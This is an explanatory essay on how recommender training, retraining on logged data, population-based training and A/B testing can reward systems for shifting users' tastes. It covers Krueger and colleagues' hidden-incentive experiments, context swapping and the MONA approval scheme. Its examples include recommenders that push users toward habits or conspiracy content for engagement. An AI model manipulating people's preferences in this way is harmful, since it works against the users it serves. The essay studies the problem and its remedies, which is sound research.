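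The incentivized episode can't be longer than the training period, because nothing that happens after training can affect the updates. If training runs from January to July, the limit is six months. Within that limit, the incentivized episode may be much longer or shorter than the intuitive episode. Carlsmith counts only consequences that occur and then affect training, not predicted ones. Spotify's forecasts would therefore not lengthen the incentivized episode in his sense, though he warns that feedback based on good predictions can train long-term behaviour in a short time.

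He illustrates the difference with a test that Krueger and colleagues ran on simple learners. Each day, the learner can either take 1 point for itself or take nothing and give the next day's learner 10 points. The designer treats each day as a separate episode and sets training to ignore rewards from later days, so the learner should always take the point. Learners trained by basic policy gradients, a family of methods that includes REINFORCE, do so, but some trained by Q-learning give up the point almost 90% of the time.

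This happens because the learner's action today is correlated with its action yesterday. Q-learning estimates each action's value from the average reward that followed it, and a learner tends to repeat whichever action has the higher estimate. Generous days therefore tend to follow other generous days, and each generous day adds 10 points to the next day's reward. Let *p* be the share of generous days that follow a generous day, and *q* the share of selfish days that do. Generosity then earns an average of 10*p* and selfishness 1 + 10*q*, so generosity gets the higher estimate whenever *p* exceeds *q* by more than 0.1. The learner then favors generosity, which raises only the next day's reward, even though its training target contains only today's reward.

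Carroll and colleagues also warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Carlsmith recommends examining the training process closely and then running experiments. For a recommender, engineers could start by checking which target the learner uses at the last step of an episode and how late an event can occur and still affect any label.

They could then add a test item to two simulators. In the first, the item earns 0.1 fewer clicks than the alternatives today but brings one extra click tomorrow, after the session has ended. The second is identical except that the extra click never comes. If recommenders trained in the first simulator show the item more often than those trained in the second, training is rewarding something beyond the session. They could estimate the length of the incentivized episode by delaying the extra click further until the difference disappears.

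The engineers would need to train several copies in each simulator. In the results that Carlsmith reprints, only two of five Q-learning agents learned to be generous, so a single run could easily miss the effect. The engineers would also need to simulate the whole process that produces the live recommender, including retraining and the choice between models, because either may reward effects that the learner's target leaves out.

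## Periodic retraining on logged data

A deployed recommender is usually one in a long series of versions. The company deploys a version, logs its recommendations and users' responses, trains the next version on those logs, and then deploys that one. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes this as a feedback loop, in which recommendations affect which responses the company can record, and the recorded responses affect the next recommendations.

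A change in a user's taste can outlast the version of the recommender that caused it. Any extra engagement that results then appears in a later version's logs. Whether training credits that engagement to the earlier recommendations depends mostly on how much history each training run covers and how the learner treats the end of a log. How often the recommender is retrained matters less directly.

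### How often companies retrain

Large services now retrain daily or continuously. *GenPage* (2026) describes a model that builds Netflix homepages. Each day, Netflix trains the previous day's model further on the latest day's data and a sample of older data. At longer intervals, it repeats the full training on a broad span of history. *Rec-Distill* (2026) describes an industrial system that trains in large batches at first and then continuously as new interactions arrive.

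Training time can limit how often a model is retrained. The e-commerce model in *TBGRecall* (2025) needed up to five days to train on one day's new data. Its engineers therefore split users at random into ten groups and train each time on the last ten days of data from one group, which takes less than a day. Snap uses a weekly cycle for a model that estimates how product changes affect different users, according to *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025), though that model is not a recommender.

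These intervals determine how soon a model picks up new behaviour, but not how far ahead training counts reward. The live-tested version of the Netflix model learns to score each title and row separately. Its horizon depends on what those scores reward, and daily updates don't lengthen that horizon.

### What a weekly log can credit

Suppose the video app has a slower version of the quiz-clip plan. It loses one click a day for five days, while the user gets used to the clips, and then gains half a click a day. By the earlier formula, it breaks even at 15 days. The app retrains every week on the past week's logs, and training credits each recommendation with the clicks that follow it in the same log.

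If a user starts the plan on the first day of the week, the log contains five days of losses and two days of gains, a total of −4 clicks. Training on this log discourages the plan. By the next week the user has formed the habit, and the log shows a gain of 3.5 clicks, but training credits that gain to the second week's recommendations. The app therefore learns to show quiz clips only to people who already like them.

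A longer log can reverse this even if the system retrains just as often. Over 21 days, a user who starts on the first day yields a net gain of three clicks. But most users would start later, so the log would miss part of their gain. If starting days are spread evenly, the average is still a loss in a 21-day log and becomes a gain only when the log covers at least 27 days. Engineers can avoid this bias by leaving out users they haven't observed for long enough.

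The log window can be much longer than the retraining interval. The simulation in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), for example, retrains its recommenders monthly, but after the first year it keeps the most recent twelve months of interactions as well as the initial data. An engineer who knows only that a system retrains every month can't tell whether its training could reward a plan that takes three months to work.

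### How a value learner joins separate logs

A learner that bootstraps can favour the five-day plan even if every log covers only seven days, provided it treats the end of a log as a cut-off, as it can at a session boundary. The logs only need to include some users who already have the habit.

Suppose the daily discount factor γ is 0.95. A user with the habit brings half a click more per day than an ordinary user, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.95) = 10 extra clicks. The last day of setup loses one click and leads to the habit, so its value is −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5 clicks. The day before is worth −1 + 0.95 × 8.5, or about 7.1 clicks, and the same calculation gives the value of each earlier day. The learner can take each step from a different user's data, so the log doesn't need to include anyone who went through the whole sequence.

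The table shows the value of carrying the plan through from each stage, compared with ordinary recommendations:

| Days of setup already done | Clicks summed over the next 7 days | Bootstrapped value, γ = 0.90 | Bootstrapped value, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | −1.1 | 3.2 |
| 1 | −2.5 | −0.2 | 4.4 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| 5 (habit formed) | 3.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

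The plan is worth starting when γ⁵ > 1/1.5, which requires a daily γ above about 0.92 (an effective horizon of about 13 days). So whether weekly retraining on the same logs discourages or rewards the shift depends on which of the two methods is used.

The table also shows that a system may have no incentive to start a shift but a clear incentive to finish one. At γ = 0.90, the learner would not start a shift in a new user, but it would finish one in any user who had already had two days of quiz clips. Even over seven days, finishing gives the higher sum once a user has had three days of clips. Users can reach that stage by accident, through random recommendations or drift.

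If the estimates start at zero and each retraining updates every estimate only once, each new version accounts for one more day of future reward than the last. At γ = 0.95, the learner would then favour starting the plan after 23 retrainings, which would take more than five months with weekly retraining but about three weeks with daily retraining. If each training run repeats the updates until the estimates settle, the first retraining is enough.

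### When joining the logs works

Joining logs, like joining sessions, works only if the recorded state reveals the shift. Carroll and colleagues (2024) think a recommender's record of past interactions is probably rich enough to recover many aspects of a user's preferences. Engineers also have commercial reasons to make that record richer. In tests of the Netflix model, adding information about the user cut prediction loss by about 6.9%, compared with 1.3% from making the model about 7.5 times larger.

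The logs also have to cover every stage of the plan. If earlier versions randomly chose one user in ten each day to see a full day of quiz clips, only one user in 100,000 would get five such days in a row. A large service might have a few hundred such users, but a small one might have none. An earlier version that often showed quiz clips would supply many more examples, so what earlier versions showed can determine which plans a later version is able to learn.

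Finally, users who look alike to the model have to respond alike, which Carroll and colleagues call the shared dynamics assumption. It could easily fail here, because most of the quiz fans in the first logs may have liked quizzes before they joined. If people who acquired the taste through the app brought the recommender only 0.2 extra clicks a day instead of 0.5, the plan would be worth starting only if γ were above about 0.96. A learner with γ = 0.95 would shift users at a loss until it had enough logs from converted users. Frequent retraining would correct the mistake sooner.

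### Long-term labels over several retrainings

A single round of training on long-term labels rewards influence only if the existing system already continues it or one recommendation can achieve it alone. Carroll and colleagues show that repeated retraining can remove this limit. Their example is YouTube in 2016, which chose videos by their predicted effect on watch time over the whole session.

The argument is that periodic retraining can make a system behave as if it planned ahead, even if it never explicitly does. The model predicts the long-term total that follows each possible recommendation, and the company deploys a version that picks the recommendation with the highest prediction, a step called policy improvement in reinforcement learning. The company then refits the predictions to the new version's logs, which is called policy evaluation. Alternating these steps is a standard way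 to find the policy with the best long-term result, and it succeeds if the predictions are accurate enough.

Suppose the app uses 30-day labels, and its first version shows quiz clips mainly to people who already like them. Occasional random recommendations provide data on the other stages of the plan, and partly formed habits don't fade. For someone who has had four days of setup, the labels show that one more day of quiz clips loses a click and then gains 14.5, so the second version finishes the plan for such users. In the second version's logs, a quiz day after only three days of setup also leads to the full habit, so the third version begins a day earlier. After five retrainings, the app starts the plan with new users.

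With seven-day labels, this process would stop after two retrainings, when it reaches users with three days of setup, as the table's seven-day column shows. Carroll and colleagues therefore suggest treating the longest horizon in the metrics such a system optimizes as its effective horizon. They add that good long-term predictions are hard to make, that user behaviour changes for other reasons, and that real services filter and reorder recommendations before showing them. Nobody has yet measured how much these complications weaken the effect.

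Labels that cover a long period also limit the benefit of retraining often. A 30-day label takes 30 days to complete, so each round of improvement takes at least a month, even if the company retrains every night. The full plan would take about five months to emerge. A bootstrapping learner can update sooner because it uses an estimate in place of the missing days.

### How retraining can reward the future at γ = 0

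So far the learner has used either a long label or a discount factor above zero. The test by Krueger and colleagues that Carlsmith describes uses a learner with neither. In their own version, they based it on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here a single agent plays against its own previous move, which it can't observe. Its rewards are:

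| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward at the current step by 0.5 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if γ is above 0.5, and an agent trained with γ = 0 should defect.

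Some Q-learning agents cooperate instead, because they tend to repeat their last move. If each move followed cooperation half the time, defecting would earn an average reward of 0 and cooperating −0.5, and the agent would learn to defect. But the agent picks at random only one time in ten and otherwise makes the move with the higher estimate, so its average for cooperating comes mostly from rounds after it cooperated, and its average for defecting mostly from rounds after it defected.

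When an agent that has cooperated for a long time defects at random, it earns 0.5 because its previous move was cooperative. This raises its estimate for defecting. If that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent starts to defect repeatedly. Only the first of these defections follows cooperation, and each later one earns −0.5, so the estimate soon falls again and the agent goes back to cooperating. Its first cooperative move earns −1, but the ones after that earn 0, and a single loss barely changes the estimate for cooperating, which is an average over many moves.

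In the runs where cooperation persisted, the estimated values of cooperating and defecting both stayed near −0.07. The reward table implies that about 93% of cooperative moves in these runs followed cooperation, compared with 43% of defections, which is why cooperating looked as good as defecting.

In three of the five runs in the paper's main results, the agent went on cooperating 80–90% of the time, compared with two of five in the runs that Carlsmith reprints. Across 30 runs, it did so in ten, and the effect persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. Krueger and colleagues gave each agent an invented memory of a defection that had earned −0.5, and began the game as if the agent had just cooperated. Without a start of this kind, the agents always learned to defect. The result proves that γ = 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it gives little indication of how often non-myopic behaviour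 arises in practice.

Pooled logs could produce a similar effect in a recommender. In the original quiz clip example, users click on 20% of the clips at first and 40% once they have the habit. Suppose one version of the app showed 95% woodworking films and 5% quiz clips, while another showed the reverse to a separate group, who acquired the habit. In the combined logs, 95% of the quiz clips went to people with the habit, so the average click rate for quiz clips is 39%. Both groups click on 30% of the films. A model with γ = 0 and no data on who has the habit will therefore recommend quiz clips to all users, including new ones, who click on only 20% of them at first.

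If habits never formed, both groups would click on quiz clips 20% of the time and the model would recommend the films. So the model recommends quiz clips to new users only because the clips change people. In effect, training has credited each clip with a gain that earlier clips produced.

This effect occurs only when the state doesn't record the shift. If the state recorded which users had the habit, the model would learn that new users prefer the films and would show them films. Likewise, if the state included the previous move of Krueger and colleagues' agent, the agent would learn that defecting earns more after either move. Bootstrapping, however, needs a state that does record the shift, so giving a model more information about its users can remove one way of rewarding a shift and open up another.

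### Drift under repeated retraining

Repeated retraining can also amplify small early differences when training gives no credit for later effects. Krauth and colleagues give an example with two film viewers, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the system first recommends a drama to both, and both rate it highly. The next version, trained on those ratings, recommends more dramas and gets more high ratings. Eventually the system predicts the same taste for both viewers, because it has never recommended anything that would tell them apart.

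A recommender retrained on logged data can misjudge users' tastes even when those tastes haven't changed. The error comes from the usual practice of pooling all past data as though each round were independent, when each round's recommendations depended on earlier responses. Krauth and colleagues correct for this by giving the logged examples different weights in training. In simulations, the correction improved predictions and could also reduce the recommender's tendency to treat everyone alike. But their model assumes that true tastes stay fixed, so the method can correct a wrong estimate of someone's taste but not a change in the taste itself.

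A recommender trained on logged data can underestimate items more when users see them less often. In *Correcting Exposure Bias for Link Recommendation*, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2021) consider a machine-learning researcher who would cite 80% of the papers they see in either machine learning or physics, but who sees 90% of the machine-learning papers and only 60% of the physics papers. A model that learns directly from the citations would estimate their relevance at 72% and 48%. In a simplified model with a few categories of paper, Gupta and colleagues prove that retraining on such data creates a feedback loop, and that the loop worsens faster for papers that people rarely see.

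*Related Pins at Pinterest* (Liu, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) describes a practical case of the problem. Pinterest's engineers trained their first ranking model on logs that no ranking model had influenced. A few months later, they trained a new model with the same features on recent logs, and it did not outperform the one already in use. The recent logs contained only responses to items that the existing model had ranked highly. The engineers then began showing randomly chosen, unranked items for a small share of requests. Models trained on this much smaller dataset outperformed models trained on the biased logs.

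The design of the model can make the narrowing worse. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (2023) examines models that represent each user and item with a list of numbers. If the list is too short, the model recommends from a smaller part of the catalogue, and later data then concentrate on those items. The paper reports experiments that repeatedly retrain such models on film and music data. Most academic tests stop after one round, but the paper argues that the difference between short and long lists may show clearly only over several.

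In all these cases the recommendations narrow, though people's tastes may stay the same. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) instead models a user's interest as changing with each recommendation, and identifies conditions under which it drifts to an extreme. According to *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020), the 2019 paper found that random exploration of a large pool of items slows the drift.

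*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a learner that models users' tastes as fixed, although its recommendations shift those tastes towards what it recommends. Under some conditions, it still learns what the population likes. But the more it exploits what it has learned instead of exploring, the more it can polarize users. Because its model doesn't allow for tastes to change, this polarization can't come from a plan to change them.

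### How lost interest limits the loop

People also lose interest in things for reasons unrelated to a recommender. *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* (Khritankov and Pilkevich, 2021) examines how this affects drift. In the paper's model, clicking on an item raises the user's interest in it by a small random amount, 0.005 on average, and ignoring the item lowers interest by a similar amount. Because people click more on what they already like, interest in an item that the system keeps showing tends to grow without limit. Khritankov and Pilkevich prove that adding random noise to the user's interest doesn't prevent this, as long as the noise is bounded and averages zero.

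Random restarts do limit it. At each step there is a probability *q* that the user's interest falls back towards a fresh random value, keeping only a fraction *s* of its current level. Expected interest then can't exceed

0.005 × (1/((1 − s)q) − 1).

If interest restarts completely once every 100 steps on average, the limit is about 0.5, which corresponds to a click rate of 62%. If it restarts once every 1,000 steps, the limit is about 5, a click rate of over 99%. Restarts always limit the loop, but when they are rare, the shift can still be very large.

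In the terms used earlier, persistence ρ equals 1 − (1 − s)q, and the limit is 0.005 × ρ/(1 − ρ). The same quantity therefore limits both drift and the gain from deliberate manipulation. The limit held in simulations with four different ways of choosing items. Without restarts, interest grew even when the system chose items entirely at random, though more slowly. That growth is purely drift, because random selection doesn't respond to incentives.

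### Evidence on the retraining interval

Few simulations can isolate the effect of retraining frequency. *Quantifying the Effects of Recommendation Systems* (2020) uses ratings of jokes to compare repeated retraining with training only once. It starts with 500 users and adds about 4,000 more. This design can show how retraining affects recommendations and ratings, but the ratings come from an existing dataset, so the recommended jokes can't change users' sense of humour.

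*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) comes closer, because the retraining interval is one of its settings. At each choice, a simulated user either follows the recommender or chooses independently. But each retraining updates both the recommender and the model of how users choose independently, so a difference in results between intervals could come from either update. A cleaner test would vary only the interval and keep the users, the log window and γ the same.

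### How refitting can lock in a shift

Regular retraining may not correct undesirable influence, because each new version starts from users' current preferences, which an earlier version may have shaped. Suppose the video app replaces a long-horizon system with one that has γ = 0 and observes each user's habits. In the logs, users who acquired the quiz habit click on 40% of quiz clips and 30% of woodworking films. The new system has no incentive to change users' habits, but it will keep showing these users quiz clips and so preserve the habit that the old system created.

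Carroll and colleagues make the same point about systems that first learn a user's preferences and then plan to satisfy them. In their conspiracy example, a system that learned Bob's preferences after his conversion would keep exposing him to conspiracy theories. Asking him again wouldn't necessarily help, because by then he would say he wants more of them.

They also consider a system that replans at every step as if the user's current preferences were permanent, so it has no incentive to make the user easier to please. It doesn't influence Bob while he has his original preferences, but if he has already been converted, it keeps influencing him. The outcome is better in their example of Derek, who wants to be a poet even though the life of a poet would make him unhappy. A system that always followed his initial wishes would encourage him forever, while one that replans would stop once he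 came to dislike being a poet.

More frequent retraining helps if people sometimes change back by themselves. Suppose the converted Bob has a 1% chance each day of returning to his old views, and the system acts on the preferences it recorded at its last retraining. Unless a retraining falls on the day he changes back, the system exposes him to conspiracy theories again and he relapses. He would escape after an average of about 100 days with daily retraining, but more than eight years with monthly retraining.

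## Choosing between models as a second optimizer

Before deploying a new version of its recommender, a company usually trains several candidates, tests each on a different group of users, and keeps the one that gets the best results. This selection is an outer optimization loop with its own horizon, which can be far longer than the one used to train the candidates.

Suppose the video app's developers train two versions of the recommender with γ = 0, and one of them happens to show quiz clips to new users. The developers test both for a week on people who see 50 items a day. The quiz version gets 2 fewer clicks per user than the other version over the first 20 items and 33 more over the remaining 330. They keep it because it finishes 31 clicks per user ahead. Training gave neither version credit for changing its users, but the test counted the clicks that the change produced.

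### Copying the best learners

Krueger and colleagues studied this effect with population-based training, a method that trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of training steps, called the interval, the method does the following:

1. It scores every learner.
2. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%.
3. It randomly changes the settings of all learners, such as how fast they learn.

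The copies inherit everything the best learners have learned as well as their hyperparameters, whereas an ordinary hyperparameter search passes on only the hyperparameters. Selection can therefore act directly on behaviour, and it does so many times in one training run.

The researchers used two small tests. One was the game against one's own previous move, in which cooperating lowers the payoff by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. In the other, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero. Predicting zero for both is best for the current step, but predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other perfectly predictable at the next step. Learners trained without an outer loop almost never gave up present performance for a later gain. With population-based training they often did, even though each learner's own training remained myopic.

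Populations ranged from 10 to 1,000 learners, and the effect was stronger in larger ones. A large population is more likely to include a learner that does unusually well by investing in the future, and selection then spreads its behaviour.

The effect was also stronger with shorter intervals. The method scored each learner only on the last step of the interval, so a longer interval did not add later rewards to the score. It made selection less frequent, and presumably gave the learners' myopic training more time to restore the intended behaviour between selections.

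### Why an interval of one step is enough

Some learners cooperated even when selection took place after every step, so that the score included no later reward. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between a learner's current move and its previous one, which also leads some Q-learning agents to cooperate.

If a learner cooperates with probability *p* at every step, its average reward is (p − 1)/2. This rises with *p* because having probably cooperated at the previous step raises the reward by more than cooperating now lowers it. More cooperative learners therefore score higher, except those that have just replaced another learner, since they didn't make the previous move in their game.

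In an example from Krueger and colleagues, five learners cooperate and each earn 0 until one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5, so the method copies it over one of the others. At the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because it defected on the previous step. If we continue the example by the same rules, both defectors earn −0.5 at the third step, and the method has replaced both with cooperators after the fifth step. In the reverse case, a lone cooperator among defectors would earn −1 on its first move, and the method would replace it at once. So in this simplified game, selection at every step can preserve cooperation but can't start it.

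To isolate the effect of a longer horizon, Krueger and colleagues ran a control experiment with REINFORCE as the outer loop instead of population-based training. REINFORCE adjusted the learners' parameters to raise total reward over the whole interval, and it produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. That fits the break-even formula, because constant cooperation loses 0.5 at the first step and gains 0.5 at each later one, so it breaks even at two steps.

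### Selection in a news recommender

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article always increases that user type's interest in the topic. Users also become more likely to return when the top article interests them. Each recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict which article the user will choose.

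The experiment trained 20 recommenders side by side in each of 20 trials, with and without selection every 10 steps. Selection used only the copying step and was based on accuracy, so the outer loop chose which networks survived but did not tune their settings.

With selection between models, accuracy rose faster. Users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

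Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Those with selection caused less change than those without it when accuracy was below 60%, but more when it was above 60%. This suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive.

The comparison is useful because accurate recommenders show people the same topics more often, which causes drift by itself. But it doesn't completely separate the two effects, because an audience of one type is also easier to predict, so high accuracy may be a result of the shift. The findings also held only when the simulation's user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

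### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the next learner placed there gets the benefit. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round.

In the two small tests, this remedy reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. In the game, a different learner now made the previous move, so cooperating only lowers a learner's own score and raises its rival's. The remedy was less effective with 10 learners and an interval of one, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also stopped the Q-learning agents from settling into cooperation.

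In the news simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed under population-based training. Krueger and colleagues explain that the 20 copies start with the same users but then diverge, so the best recommendations in one copy may be wrong in another. Without selection, swapping mainly made learning harder.

Farquhar and colleagues add that learners eventually return to environments they have already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. When they reran the simulation with 100 random seeds, swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced the drift in preferences, but later made the recommenders more accurate and led to more drift in the end. Even random recommendations caused some drift in this simulation. Their remedy, which gives no credit for effects that pass through changed preferences, reduced the drift.

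### How long live tests look ahead

An A/B test can select for effects on users in the same way, although people usually make the final decision and consider more than the test result. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run more than 100,000. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months.

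A test's horizon depends on both its length and which days it counts. Take the slower quiz plan, which loses one click a day for five days and then gains half a click a day. The table shows how a version that follows this plan would compare with an ordinary version, in clicks per user:

| Length of test | All days counted | First three days dropped | Last day only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −4.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
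| 14 days | −0.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 21 days | +3.0 | +6.0 | +0.5 |

One platform at the workshop ignores the first few days of each test because users often react to novelty. This is statistically sensible, but it leaves out part of the early loss from shifting someone's tastes. In the example, dropping three days lowers the break-even point from 15 days to 9. Counting only the last day, as the population-based training experiments did with the last step, leaves out the loss entirely.

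Some effects take much longer to appear. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a change in how a social media service ranks content can take about a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a one-week test captures only about 15% of it. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) questions whether even a published 150-day test was long enough for the recommender and its mix of users to settle.

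The workshop participants agreed that short and long tests usually show effects in the same direction. At Netflix, for example, decisions after two weeks would have matched those after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. The outer horizon therefore matters little for decisions about most product changes, but changes to signals of content quality are among the recognized exceptions.

YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above the comparison group's. Engagement under the slow quiz plan also falls before it rises, so a short test would reject both changes, while a longer test would accept them.

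### Who collects the later gain

Unlike context swapping, most A/B tests assign each user to one version for the whole test. If a version changes a user's tastes in the first few days, it also gets credit for the clicks that follow.

*Experimenting, Fast and Slow* (Feng, Daulton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tuning system at Meta that comes closer to swapping, though its purpose is statistical. The system adjusts numerical settings, such as the weights a recommender gives to different predictions. It runs a series of short tests, each lasting a few hours or days, and randomly reassigns users for each one, so each setting inherits similar aftereffects from earlier settings.

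Reassigning users probably weakens the reward for slow influence, because the later gain is credited to whichever setting the user gets next. It wouldn't stop the faster quiz plan, which breaks even after 40 items, because someone who sees 50 items a day sees 150 during a three-day test.

The Meta system also runs a two-week test alongside the short ones and uses a statistical model to predict two-week results for new settings, so it still optimizes for results about two weeks away. A handful of weights can't encode a separate plan for each user, but they can favour a type of content that slowly forms habits.

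Some tests withhold all the changes under test from a group of users for much longer. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook maintain these holdout groups to measure the combined effect of many experiments over time. A holdout extends the outer horizon only if the company acts on the result. Even then, the company learns little from a combined result about which change to keep, so the holdout selects only weakly among individual versions.

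A holdout for one feature can select more strongly. Sigerson and colleagues describe a group of Facebook users whose feed used fewer quality signals, including those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active. A decision based on activity would therefore have favoured removing the signals if made after one month, but keeping them if made after two years.

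### Predicting the long-term result

Companies often can't wait for long-term results, so they use a surrogate metric, which predicts them from early behaviour. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of predicting the number of daily users six months ahead from seven days of engagement. The simplest surrogate is the early value of the company's target metric, and the participants found it hard to improve on. With such a surrogate, a company may be aiming at a six-month goal while its outer loop still rewards only first-week results.

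More elaborate surrogates can reward a change for a later gain before it happens. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 196 past experiments at DoorDash, the delivery company. Its method predicts a new change's effect on day 55 from the first 20 days of its experiment, by finding past experiments with similar early daily effects.

Like Spotify's forecasts of listening habits, such a prediction can reward kinds of influence that have happened before, possibly including the slow quiz plan. The prediction covers the effect around day 55 rather than the total up to then, so the early loss wouldn't count against the plan.

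Standard surrogate methods assume that a change affects the long-term outcome only through the early behaviour they measure. Hartog and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails when users remain exposed to the change after the measurement period. The prediction would then miss a shift in taste that becomes visible only later.

Surrogates can also become unreliable when teams optimize them. A workshop participant gave the example of a past correlation between engagement at 7 days and at 60 days. A team could raise 7-day engagement by sending notifications every seven days, but 7-day engagement would then no longer predict engagement at 60 days.

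*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Wang and Tonon, 2026) shows that a change can look good in the short term and neutral in the long term, yet produce less total value because users leave. Its method estimates users' remaining value. A company that selected versions on this estimate would extend its outer horizon to the user's whole remaining time on the service.

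### Automated selection

Several companies now use AI agents to run much of this outer loop. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that improves a reinforcement-learning recommender at YouTube. One agent proposes changes and checks them on logged data. Another chooses which to test on live users, based partly on earlier live results. Together they run on the order of 100 experiments a week, while people doing the same work run roughly one to ten. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the final metrics.

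The paper describes two nested optimizations. The inner one trains a model to do best on an engineered reward, and the outer one looks for the optimizer, network design and reward definition whose trained model does best on YouTube's main business metrics. In one case, the agents spent two weeks tuning four settings of the reward using only live results. This raised the metric for YouTube as a whole by 0.05%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01% to 0.08%. Tests this precise could also favour a version that gains a few hundredths of a percent by shifting users' tastes, even if nobody intended it.

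Other systems work similarly. In *AgenticRecTune* (2026), agents schedule live tests after human review and store the results for the next round of proposals. *A/B Agent* (2026) repeatedly adjusts a recommender's parameters using live metrics, and *AutoLR* (2026) lists several more such loops.

*Weight Coding* (2026) comes closer to population-based training, because its agents edit a trained model's weights directly. The agents keep edits that help the model retrieve items that users engaged with in logged data, and engineers then test the edited models on about 10 million users per group for about a week. Changing users can't help an edit get selected while the agents rely on fixed logs, but it could if the agents used results from these live tests to choose the next edits.

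### Whether companies tune γ this way

An outer loop can also choose how far ahead the recommender plans. Some engineers set γ without live users. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022), for example, compares five values of γ between 0.5 and 0.999 on a fixed dataset and selects 0.99. A fixed dataset can't respond to a new policy, so the comparison probably didn't reward policies for changing users. Kuaishou's engineers, by contrast, chose 0.95 per session based on live results.

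*AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coupon recommender that learns a different discount factor, γ, for each state. The paper compares it with a standard version of the same algorithm in a four-week test on about a million users at JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company. The learned factors led to more orders per user for nearly the same spending on discounts. The live results showed which method earned more, but they weren't used to train the factors. The test measured orders, so it can't show whether customers' preferences changed.

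These examples make it likely that live tests sometimes select a longer horizon because it influences users more effectively, though none demonstrates it. In the slow quiz plan, a recommender with γ = 0.95 per day starts shifting new users, while one with γ = 0.90 does not. If the app counted every day of a two-week test, it would choose 0.90, because the 0.95 version would still be half a click behind. In a three-week test, the 0.95 version would be three clicks ahead, so the app would choose it.

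## Ways to limit the incentive

The quiz-clip app would leave its users' tastes alone if neither its training nor its selection counted reward beyond the break-even point, k(1 + c/g). A designer can do this by shortening the horizon. A designer can also keep the horizon and change the reward to shrink the later gain *g*, which moves the break-even point further away or removes it.

### Shortening the horizon

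Shortening the horizon requires little knowledge of users, and it works if the horizon ends before the reward gained from shifting a user can exceed the reward lost in doing so. In the political news simulation, episodes of 14 articles would be short enough.

But a short horizon also excludes benefits that take time. Podcast habits on Spotify form over months, and Facebook users took most of a year to respond to getting fewer notifications. A horizon has to be far longer than 14 articles to reward those changes. A designer who chooses a short horizon has to protect slow benefits with separate rules, such as a cap on notifications.

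The way the designer shortens the horizon also matters, because a hard window can remove the incentive while keeping more of the medium-term benefit than discounting does. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes such a window, called M-step myopia, in which training counts reward over the next *M* steps and ignores any later reward. For the quiz clips, a window of 40 items removes the incentive, and a click 30 items ahead can still count in full. Discounting alone removes the incentive only if γ is at most 0.966, and that click then counts for at most 35%.

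The window moves with the user, so it can still reward the recommender for finishing a shift that began by chance. For someone who has already seen ten quiz clips, the break-even point is 20 items, well within a 40-item window.

### Replacing foresight with approval

A fully myopic system avoids most of these problems but can't learn anything that pays off later. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, is an attempt to give it some foresight from another source. At each step the learner picks the action with the highest value of

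rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer may be a person, a panel or another model. The learner gets no credit for later rewards themselves, so a plan that works in a way the overseer doesn't recognize earns nothing extra.

In the quiz-clip app, a new user clicks on 30% of films and 20% of clips. The learner would therefore show clips only if the overseer's approval were more than 0.1 higher for clips than for films. An overseer who sees no value in the habit wouldn't give clips that much extra approval, but the same overseer could approve a podcast that a listener is likely to value for months.

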